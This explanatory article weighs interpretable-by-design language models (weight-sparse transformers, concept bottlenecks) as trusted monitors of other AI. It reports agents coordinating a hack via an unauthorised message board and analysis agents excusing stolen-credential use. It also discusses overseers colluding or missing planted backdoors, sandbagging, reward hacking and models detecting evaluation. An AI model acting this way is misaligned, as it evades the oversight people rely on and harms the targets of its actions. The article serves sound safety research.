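# Interpretable-by-design AI models as trusted overseers

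## What is an interpretable-by-design model, and why might one be trusted to oversee other AI?

An interpretable-by-design model is an AI model whose makers choose its architecture or training so that people can understand how it computes its outputs. Most AI models are not built this way. Their developers choose the data and the learning procedure, and the procedure then sets billions of numerical values that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares this process to growing a plant in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), because people set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. One proposed use for interpretable-by-design models is as overseers, which read the actions, outputs or reasoning of other AI systems and flag, score or block them. Proponents hope that people could trust such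 an overseer because they know how it works, and could then use it to check systems they do not understand.

AI overseers are needed because AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running code over many steps, can produce more material than people can read. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three people produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the three faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and some 1.2 million file fragments. METR had to give much of the reading to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents", and spent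 roughly $400,000 on running them.

METR found that these agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The news outlet Semafor described a case in which one analysis agent failed to identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was in fact the attackers' own message board. METR also acknowledged that its method was not robust against deception by the analysis agents.

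Using AI to monitor other AI is already routine. Typically, one frontier agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. OpenAI does this with its own coding agents. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor built on the GPT-5.4 Thinking model that reads sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. AISI's researchers are uneasy about how long this will work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

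Putting a person at the end of the chain is a limited safeguard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent systems give users almost no means of checking what they are told to check, and that long use of automation wears down the critical skills needed for checking. Someone who relies on a monitoring model therefore needs a reason to trust it.

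### Three grounds for trusting an overseer

An overseer can fail by missing bad conduct or by deliberately letting it through, perhaps colluding with the system it oversees. There are broadly three reasons to expect it to do neither: it is weak, it has done well in tests, or people understand how it works.

The argument from weakness is that a small model cannot plan and conceal sabotage, so any mistakes it makes are unintentional. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a trusted monitor gives each output of a stronger, untrusted model a suspicion score and sends those with high scores to a human auditor. It notes that this works only partly against subtle backdoors, which are concealed flaws that the stronger model plants in its work. When the monitor cannot follow the stronger model's reasoning at all, developers instead use an isolated copy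 of the untrusted model as the monitor, giving up the weakness that was the reason for trusting it. Weakness therefore becomes a poorer basis for trust as the monitored systems improve. The argument also depends on testing, since people usually learn what a model cannot do by trying to make it do it.

Test records are easier to get. Hall and Thompson ran several recent models over agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of innocent logs raised an alarm, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) and around 80 per cent of cases of sandbagging (hiding an ability). Trying to catch the remaining cases produced more false alarms. Such figures are useful for judging average skill but much less useful for judging rare failures. Suppose an overseer with a true failure rate of *p* is tested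 on *n* inputs drawn at random from those it will later meet. Its chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a clean record excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. An overseer that fails once in a million inputs would have a 99 per cent chance of passing ten thousand tests in a row. If it then read ten million actions a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

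The assumption of a random draw is also doubtful. A system trying to get past an overseer will search for inputs on which the overseer fails, and no test set resembles the inputs it finds. Models may also behave differently under test. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that models can already detect when someone is evaluating them. Amodei compares looking for deceit in outward behaviour to asking a person whether he is a terrorist, which may teach you something but is plainly unreliable.

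Understanding how a model works can justify confidence about how it will handle inputs nobody has tried, which neither its weakness nor its test record can do. That confidence is the whole reason for wanting an overseer that people can read. A programmer who has read a ten-line sorting routine knows what it will do with lists it has never been given, whereas a tester who has only watched it sort a thousand lists has to extrapolate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that tries to estimate how a network will behave from its internal values, makes it a rule never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour already seen. Under that rule, a low error on 100 random inputs does not justify concluding that the average error is low. ARC says this approach appeals for safety because people could estimate how often catastrophic outputs will occur before seeing one. It acknowledges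 that this is far off, since it has no fully understood, non-trivial example of the kind of learned structure its method must handle.

### What there is to understand

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a given position, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Everything that an early layer contributes to a later one travels through it.

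Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The model computes three short vectors for each position, called a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier position, the more of the earlier position's value the model copies across. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately through many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function. To make a prediction after the last layer, the model scores each candidate token *y*. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write this score as the product *h*ᵀ*W*ᵧ, where *h* is the final vector and *W*ᵧ is a list of numbers specific to that token. A fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities.

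A transformer's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. Understanding a transformer means knowing what its activations represent and how its weights turn one set of activations into the next. In a dense model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others.

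The tangle of connections would matter less if each neuron stood for one thing. Usually it does not. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a single neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more concepts than the network has units. They illustrate it with a toy network that squeezes a list *x* of five feature values into a list *h* of two numbers and then tries to recover the original:

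*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses *W* and *b* to make the recovered values *x*′ close to *x*, giving more weight to errors on important features. Two numbers allow only two directions at right angles to each other. When the features are often active together, the network gets the lowest error by keeping the two most important and dropping the others. When each feature is zero most of the time, the network can represent more of them along overlapping directions, because they are rarely active together and the ReLU removes much of the small interference that remains. Concepts in real text are also sparse, so few sentences concern both tax law and volcanoes.

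The number of features makes networks hard to interpret. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of its time, and believes that even a small model may have a billion or more. Superposition also undermines the obvious method of interpretation, which is to label each neuron based on the texts that activate it most. The same neuron may play an unrelated role in texts that nobody examined, which are the ones the label was supposed to help us understand.

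A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they could see a feature for Dallas activate one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. Researchers check that a proposed circuit is the real one by ablating units, which means replacing their activity with zero, an average or some other value, and seeing what changes. The circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives the ablation of everything else, and necessary if ablating the circuit alone destroys the behaviour.

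At least one clean demonstration shows that a circuit can be used to predict a model's behaviour on untested inputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Among other behaviours, they traced how a model chose between closing a list with one bracket and closing a nested list with two. The model averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compared the average with a threshold. An average shrinks as the text grows, so the circuit implied that the model would close a long enough nested list with only one bracket. Both the extracted circuit and the full model made this error. The circuit also implied that a stray open bracket in an earlier code comment would push the model towards closing a flat list with two brackets, and it did. Long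 nested lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

This is a small task in a small model, and the prediction was of a particular failure. Predicting that no failure will occur is harder, because it also requires knowing that nothing outside the circuit will ever interfere.

### Reading a finished model and building a readable one

Post hoc interpretability tries to explain an ordinary model after it has been trained. A researcher may train a probe, a small separate classifier that looks for a concept in the activations, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. The weakness of these methods is that the explanation is separate from the model's own computation. Madsen and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether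 the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, and the rest goes unexplained. Ablation and similar interventions get closer to what the model does, but they produce many small, local findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), classes a model as interpretable by design if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A probe doesn't meet this test, because the model runs the same without it. The oldest examples are simple statistical models such as linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum that anyone can inspect, but these are far too limited for language. Among current language models, some keep nearly all weights at zero so that each unit has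 few connections, and others route the prediction through a layer of named, human-readable concepts. The label covers changes to training as well as to architecture. *How interpretability can be impactful* also separates these two approaches, and distinguishes both from tools for inspecting finished models.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a model is transparent. Some designs let part of the information bypass the readable components to keep performance up. The survey still counts these designs as interpretable by design, though it acknowledges that they lose some fidelity. People also still have to do the work of interpreting a readable model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues spent roughly a researcher's working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

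### The argument in four steps

The case for an interpretable overseer has this form:

1. People can understand the model well enough.
2. The model is capable enough for the job of oversight.
3. What people understand about it bears on the failures that matter.
4. People may therefore rely on it as an overseer.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Researchers may understand too little of the model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted, even though these models are much smaller than frontier ones. Some researchers think this shortfall is permanent. Leo Gao, who led the sparse-circuits work, defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One critic replied that a capable model absorbs too much of the world's detail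 for any human to hold in mind. The critic added that even a full answer to one narrow question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it.

An overseer must also be capable. Even a perfectly transparent monitor will approve a stronger agent's code if it cannot follow what the code does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense models of equal ability, and they doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. Madsen and colleagues dispute that interpretability has to require so much extra computing power. They report that their concept-based design adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale. Even if they are right, the small models that are easiest to understand are also the least able to oversee other AI.

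The third step, which is easy to overlook, is that researchers must understand the parts of the model that produce its verdicts and know what a dangerous mechanism there would look like. Someone who fully understood how an overseer matches quotation marks and brackets would still not know whether it would excuse a theft of credentials because "the board" had approved it.

The conclusion also does not follow automatically from the first three steps. The bracket-counting model is well understood, but it gives wrong answers on long lists. Understanding a model shows whether and where it can be trusted, and it may show that the model cannot be trusted at all. An attacker who obtains the same explanation learns where the model is vulnerable. Someone has to decide how many errors the job can tolerate and what backup is needed when the overseer errs.

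Gao responds to such doubts by arguing that even partial understanding is useful. He compares it to debugging a program with a proper debugger instead of printing out a few values, since the debugger exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer did not know he was making. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice which changes will break it. That seems right, and it supports using interpretable models as one check among several, but it does not justify step 4, where people accept the overseer's verdict without checking it. Gao himself says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures of interpretability.

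### Where the idea came from

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan described an early version of the proposal. He wanted transparency research to let developers determine, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He argued that testing in simulation could not establish this, because deployment presents situations that nobody can simulate, including some that the system itself causes. He hoped that developers could regularise models for transparency, which means adding a penalty to the training objective for whatever makes a model hard to understand, with little or no loss in performance.

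Filan added the condition that the tools used to inspect a model, and the methods for interpreting what they show, should be trusted algorithms. A machine-learning system should do this work only if people have already made it transparent and verified it. If AI overseers meet this condition, people can verify one model, which may then help verify another, without ever relying on a system that nobody has examined. METR's investigators could not meet it because they had a thousand transcripts to get through and no verified model to read them.

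Filan was optimistic that models could be made legible without losing much performance. He cited research suggesting that many different models perform about equally well on a task, so that some of them should be legible, and other work that trained networks to behave like small decision trees. A commenter replied that the trees did well only on simple problems. On recognising certain speech sounds, the ordinary network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The commenter also doubted that anyone understands even a laptop in the detail Filan wanted, though engineers design laptops to be understood. Filan granted that it was an open question whether transparency was feasible, and that notions such as "belief" and "optimisation", which an inspector would need to recognise inside a network, still lacked good computational definitions.

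Five years later, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tentatively offered to fund this kind of work. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a request for proposals in technical AI safety, listed "more transparent architectures" among 21 research areas. It described a trade-off between staying close to frontier language models, so that findings transfer and the design might be able to compete, and departing from them to make the model much more legible. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider projects at many points in between. Suggestions included eliminating superposition, dividing a network into modules that each make sense alone, and replacing parts of a network with plain-language questions whose answers feed the next layer. Applicants had to plan for a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which is very small, and check that the result was easier to interpret. Translating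 a component into English would not be enough to show this, since even a matrix multiplication can be described in English.

In the call, Open Philanthropy valued these models chiefly as simpler stand-ins for studying opaque ones and did not propose them as overseers. In the section on making models robust, it warned against relying too heavily on monitor models of any sort, because they "will also have defects" and an adversary could learn to evade them. It also set a high bar for proposals on transparent architectures, writing that the topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misdirected ones. It encouraged applicants who were considering more than one area to pick another.

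## How does a weight-sparse transformer work, and what can be read from it?

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the weight-sparse transformer in November 2025. They forced most of its weights to zero, hoping to prevent a tangle of connections from forming. They thought a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, would be easier to follow. In a dense model, nothing discourages spreading a concept over hundreds of channels of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in it). Having so few connections encourages the sparse model to keep each concept in one place.

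### Training with most weights at zero

The models closely resemble GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 channels wide, and process at most 256 tokens at a time. Their training data is Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. The researchers hoped the simple part would make interesting circuits appear in small models, but they did not test whether it did.

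At each training step, a standard optimiser computes a small change Δ*W* to each weight matrix *W*. The training program then keeps the *k* entries with the largest magnitude and sets the others to zero:

*W* ← Topₖ(*W* + Δ*W*)

Every matrix, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, keeps the same fraction of its entries. A weight that has gone to zero can return, because the optimiser keeps computing changes for it and a large enough change puts it back among the top *k*. *k* starts at the size of the whole matrix and shrinks steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end up with about 1 weight in 1,000.

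The method fixes the number of nonzero weights but not the size of the matrices, so researchers can widen a model without adding connections. Widening reduces the pressure towards superposition because the model has more units, each with fewer connections.

The method also limits activations, though much less severely than weights. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the model keeps roughly the largest quarter of the values by magnitude and zeroes the rest. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the balance between ability and readability. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) instead combines sparse activations with ordinary dense weights. In its small model of children's stories, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once.

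OpenAI deliberately left one part of its models dense, a table that lists, for every token, how much to raise or lower the score of each possible next token. Anyone can read the table even when it is full, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. Other design choices are less settled. For example, the researchers guarantee each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive, but they are not sure they would do this again.

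### Cutting a circuit out of the model

Even with 999 of every 1,000 weights removed, a model has far too many left for anyone to find a behaviour by looking through them. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must use a file's name to choose whether the program should open the file for reading or for writing. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

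A circuit consists of nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one number within a query, key or value), or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads it or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight connecting two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Some earlier work treated a whole attention head (one complete set of queries, keys and values) as a single unit, which left everything inside the head unexplained.

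The search gives every node *i* an adjustable number *τᵢ*. If *τᵢ* is positive, the node works normally. If not, the program freezes it at its average activity *x̄ᵢ* over the training text:

*xᵢ* → *mᵢxᵢ* + (1 − *mᵢ*)*x̄ᵢ*,  where *mᵢ* = 1 if *τᵢ* > 0 and *mᵢ* = 0 otherwise

A second round of training freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the *τ* values. It minimises the task loss plus a small penalty for each node that stays on. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the researchers use the slope of a smooth curve to compute the updates. They then look for the number of nodes that brings the task loss to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They make 256 such runs for each pairing of model and task to tune the settings.

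The same nodes stay on or off at every position in the text and for every example of the task, so a circuit found this way is a proposed explanation of how the model does the task in general. Tracing a single prompt supports a narrower explanation, because a different prompt may produce a different trace.

The main quantitative result is that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than those of a dense model that predicts its training text equally well. The gap was similar at every task loss the researchers set as a target. When they froze only the nodes in a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

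The figure of 16 measures circuit size, which Gao and colleagues call only a proxy for how understandable a circuit is. It comes from tasks they chose for being simple and unambiguous. Freezing nodes at their average is also a fairly lenient test. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from what the model computes.

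### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit is the researchers' tidiest example, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark, but it must close with the same type. The model receives code with an open string and must produce the matching quotation mark.

The circuit works as follows:

1. The model looks up a vector for each token. The vector for an opening double quote puts a signal in one residual channel, and the vector for an opening single quote puts a signal in another.
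2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these signals. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both types of opening quote. The other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector's output as its key and the classifier's output as its value. At the final token, where the model must make its prediction, the head's query is a positive constant.
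4. The head copies the value from the opening quote to the final token. A positive number there raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative one raises the score of a closing single quote.

The attention step is ordinary arithmetic. If *q* is the query at the final token and *kⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the key and value at an earlier position *j*, the head outputs

∑ⱼ *aⱼvⱼ*,  where *aⱼ* = exp(*qkⱼ*) / ∑ᵢ exp(*qkᵢ*)

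The key is large at the opening quote and small at the other tokens, so nearly all the weight *a* falls on the quote. The sum is therefore close to the quote's value, and the text inside the string hardly affects it.

The circuit's two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The model uses the other 32 on other kinds of text. Gao and colleagues take the low total as a hopeful sign that someone could have found this circuit just by following connections, with no task to guide the search. That would help people inspect an overseer, because they will not have a task written in advance for every way it might go wrong. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explores a similar possibility for single weights.

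The researchers also checked whether the parts mean the same thing on ordinary code. The channel that carries the head's answer did, staying positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere across the whole training text. They acknowledge picking this channel as a good example, and some other nodes respond to more than one thing.

The description of the query as constant is slightly too simple. Holding it constant over the whole training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, about 18 per cent of the rise that zeroing caused. That error is small for a model of Python, but it shows that a description can be almost perfect on a task and still leave out something the model uses elsewhere.

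Other circuits are harder to read. In one task, the code defines a variable called "current" as either a set or a string, and the model must later follow the variable with an operation that suits its type. The circuit uses two steps of attention. When the variable is defined, one head copies its name onto the token that holds its initial value. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name as both query and key to find that token, and copies the type from it. The seven attention channels involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without the task. The circuit for counting brackets has six channels with 283 connections, and the researchers left out further components with another 1,217.

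The strength of a signal can matter as well as its presence. Some channels take one of three distinct levels, depending on whether the code is outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. Other channels grow steadily through the text so that the model favours recent tokens. A label such as "quote detector" is therefore only part of an explanation, which must also account for the signal's strength or show that it makes no difference.

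### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute to run, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected them with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP step.

Each bridge has an encoder *f*, which turns dense activations *d* into sparse ones, and a decoder *g*, which goes the other way. Training does three things besides teaching the sparse model to predict code:

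- It pushes *f*(*d*) towards the sparse model's real activations *s*, and *g*(*s*) towards *d*.
- It runs the dense model up to some layer, translates, and lets the sparse model finish. The result should match the dense model's own prediction.
- It does the same in the opposite direction, starting in the sparse model and finishing in the dense one.

The researchers train on hybrid runs because two sets of activations could be numerically similar but differ in a small way that later layers depend on. Ideally they would train on every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer, so they train only on runs that switch once.

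They tested the bridges by steering, which means changing an activation on purpose and watching the output. They first found a channel in the sparse model that seemed to stand for some concept. They then took the difference between its activity *c* on the actual prompt and its activity *c*′ on a contrasting prompt, and translated that difference into a change in the dense model's activations:

Δ*d* = *α*(*c*′ − *c*)**g**

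Here **g** is the part of the decoder that belongs to the channel, and *α* sets the strength from 0 to 1.

In the first experiment, the researchers steered a channel that classified quote types in a four-layer sparse model tied to a four-layer dense one. The prompt contained a double-quoted string. When they steered the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, the dense model's probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. The second experiment concerned Python lines, where "while True" is followed by a colon and "return True" is not. One sparse channel was strongly negative on lines that began with words such as "if" or "while". When the researchers steered this channel towards its "while True" value on a "return True" line, the dense model became more likely to produce a colon, although the effect was weaker than with the quotes.

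Both results are evidence that the dense model represents something like the concept found in the sparse model, in a place that affects its output. Neither shows that the dense model computes the concept in the same way, since steering changes a value after the model has computed it. The researchers present the work as preliminary. If a company used a bridged sparse model to explain a dense overseer, anyone reading the sparse circuit would also be trusting the bridge, which would have to be accurate on the unusual inputs where the overseer is most likely to fail.

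### What the researchers would do with it

Gao and colleagues propose two uses for the method. The more ambitious is to build a series of readable models reaching the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. In the post announcing the paper, they call a fully interpretable model of moderate size their main goal, because it could help people develop a general theory of how such systems think. They also find it plausible that transformers of every size, sparse or dense, learn the same recurring circuit patterns. If so, someone who had catalogued the patterns in a readable model would know what to look for in a frontier model.

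The evidence that sparse and dense models share patterns is limited so far. They had trouble with largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But some tokens are harder to predict than others, so any two competent models would agree to a good extent however they worked inside.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Sheng and Fu used the same kind of sparse training on models that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Sparse training still worked with this extra stage, and a model with 75 per cent of its weights at zero kept strong accuracy on the basic version of the task. However, its circuits shared few connections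 with those of a dense model, in some cases hardly more than chance would produce. Much of the apparently high overlap in attention heads also disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Low overlap does not rule out a common pattern, because two models can carry out the same steps in different places, but it does mean that researchers cannot transfer a circuit from one model to another by matching up the parts.

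The other, narrower proposal is to train a bridged sparse model only on text that involves one important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. Gao and colleagues suggest that the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This is closer to what an overseer needs, since the people relying on it care far more about a few of its judgements than about its general knowledge. However, all the circuits traced so far concern punctuation and syntax. Commenting on the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably takes far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be very large, probably too large to understand without automated help, and they accept that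 capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### Starting from a finished model

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge, as the original paper did. Several newer methods avoid the problem by starting from an already trained dense model and making part of it sparse.

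*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights dense and removes links between tokens. It adds an open-or-shut gate for each pair of positions *i* and *j*. The probability that the gate opens depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*, and a shut gate lets nothing through. Further training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the model's prediction loss near a chosen target. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent of the links remained, and the loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in models trained this way needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

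That is a much larger model than any that Gao and colleagues trained, but the two kinds of sparsity reveal different things. After the gating treatment, a reader can see which earlier words the model drew on. The weights inside each head and MLP are still dense, so what these parts do with the words is as hard to follow as before. An inspector might be able to tell whether an overseer drew on a suspicious line of code, but would need to read the weights to learn why it classified the line as harmless.

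In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace each dense weight matrix *W* with a product of two sparse matrices, *W* ≈ *AB*. Each unit between *A* and *B* takes input from a few channels and writes to a few others, much as a neuron does in a model that was sparse from the start. They choose *A* and *B* so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as *W* on sample text, within a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

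They applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. Small errors added up over the layers and left the loss at 3.90. They then retrained the surviving entries without allowing new ones, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. On two of four test tasks, the circuits from both models were about equally good. On the other two, the converted model's circuits still passed, but removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm, which suggests that the search had missed what that model was using.

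If this holds up, it removes a large part of the training cost. But the test was mild: only about 68 per cent of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues switched off the limit on activations when they trained the comparison model. They also caution against assuming that each unit stands for one thing or acts independently of the others. Because the converted model differs from the original, anyone who wanted to rely on the explanation would have to use the converted model as the overseer and accept any loss of ability.

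Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, comes closest to the proposal about a single important behaviour. The method trains an existing model to carry out one chosen behaviour with fewer connections. In each round, a program ranks the connections by their importance to the behaviour, cuts the least important (up to 30 per cent), and trains a small add-on to the weights until the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's outputs. If accuracy on the behaviour or general language ability drops too far, the program undoes the round and tries a smaller cut. In 30 of 32 cases, covering four behaviours and eight models of up to about 4 billion parameters, the final circuits were smaller than those from the best method that leaves the weights unchanged, by a factor of 8 on average.

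Small circuits make exhaustive checks possible. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of connections in 19 of them and found that 11 had no superfluous connections. No computer could finish that test on a circuit of 400 connections. But he counts connections between whole attention heads and whole MLPs, so a circuit with 13 connections may still involve a great deal of computation inside those components. The connections outside the circuit are also active again when the full model runs, and the behaviour may partly depend on them.

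The method also needs pairs of prompts that have the same form but different correct next tokens. Such pairs are obvious for subject-verb agreement, one of the four behaviours, but not for deception. A researcher would have to write prompts that differ only in whether someone is being deceived, and a circuit found with them would explain how the model handles deception only to the extent that the prompts represent it.

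## How does a language model that predicts through named concepts work?

Developers of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of concepts and train the model to compute its answers from them. The reader therefore knows in advance what each unit is meant to represent, whereas the reader of a weight-sparse transformer has to work it out. Someone still has to check that the units represent the intended concepts and that nothing else affects the answer.

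### Concepts between the input and the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a neural network into two functions. The first, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as an x-ray of a knee, and gives a value to each concept on a list, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". The second, *f*, takes only those values and predicts the answer, in this case how severe the patient's arthritis is:

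*ĉ* = *g*(*x*),  *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Researchers built a model that predicts through named concepts by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and adding a training loss that pushes each unit towards its concept's label. The training data must therefore include concept labels as well as answers.

Users can then correct the model's concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that concept's value, and *f* will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues note that this would not work in a model that predicts concepts alongside its answer, because changing a concept would leave the answer the same. If the answer depends on both the concepts and the raw input, changing a concept does affect the answer, but nobody can isolate that effect because the input also affects the answer directly.

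On the x-rays, with 10 concepts, the bottleneck model made slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it chose the wrong species 20 per cent of the time, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. The error rate was 24 per cent when the researchers trained the two functions separately. Training them together closes most of the gap with the ordinary network because it can adjust the concept values to reduce mistakes in the answer, but these adjustments may also move the values away from their labels.

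The bird labels were also crude. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that the original annotators recorded what they could see in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues replaced these records with a majority vote for each species. Every crow in the training data is therefore labeled as having black wings, even if its wings are out of sight. A unit trained on such labels learns something closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings" than to "has black wings in this photograph".

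### Moving the idea to text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues added concept layers to existing language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They began with classification, such as deciding whether a Yelp review is positive or negative. They used ChatGPT to generate a few hundred concepts for each dataset and a small model to score how closely each text matched each concept. They then trained a concept layer to reproduce these scores, and a final layer to classify the text from a weighted sum of the active concepts, with most of the weights set to zero.

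On all four datasets, the model's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary model's. Some of that accuracy came from a correction step, without which the model was 1 to 5 points less accurate than the ordinary one. ChatGPT had written a separate list of concepts for each class, and the correction set a concept's score to zero on every text from a different class. The correction therefore uses the right answer to alter the concept labels. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price is given a score of zero for "overpriced". The unit for that concept then learns partly about prices and partly about whether the reviewer was satisfied.

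Sun and colleagues also deleted the concept "overpriced" from the model, which then reclassified 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 per cent of these reviews complained about overpricing. If that judgement was right, the concept had made the model classify the other 21 per cent as negative even though they did not complain about overpricing.

Generating text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed a layer of unlabelled units beside the concept layer, and the model uses both to produce its output. But the model could then rely on the unlabelled units alone. To prevent this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the concept from the unlabelled units, while training those units to keep the classifier from succeeding.

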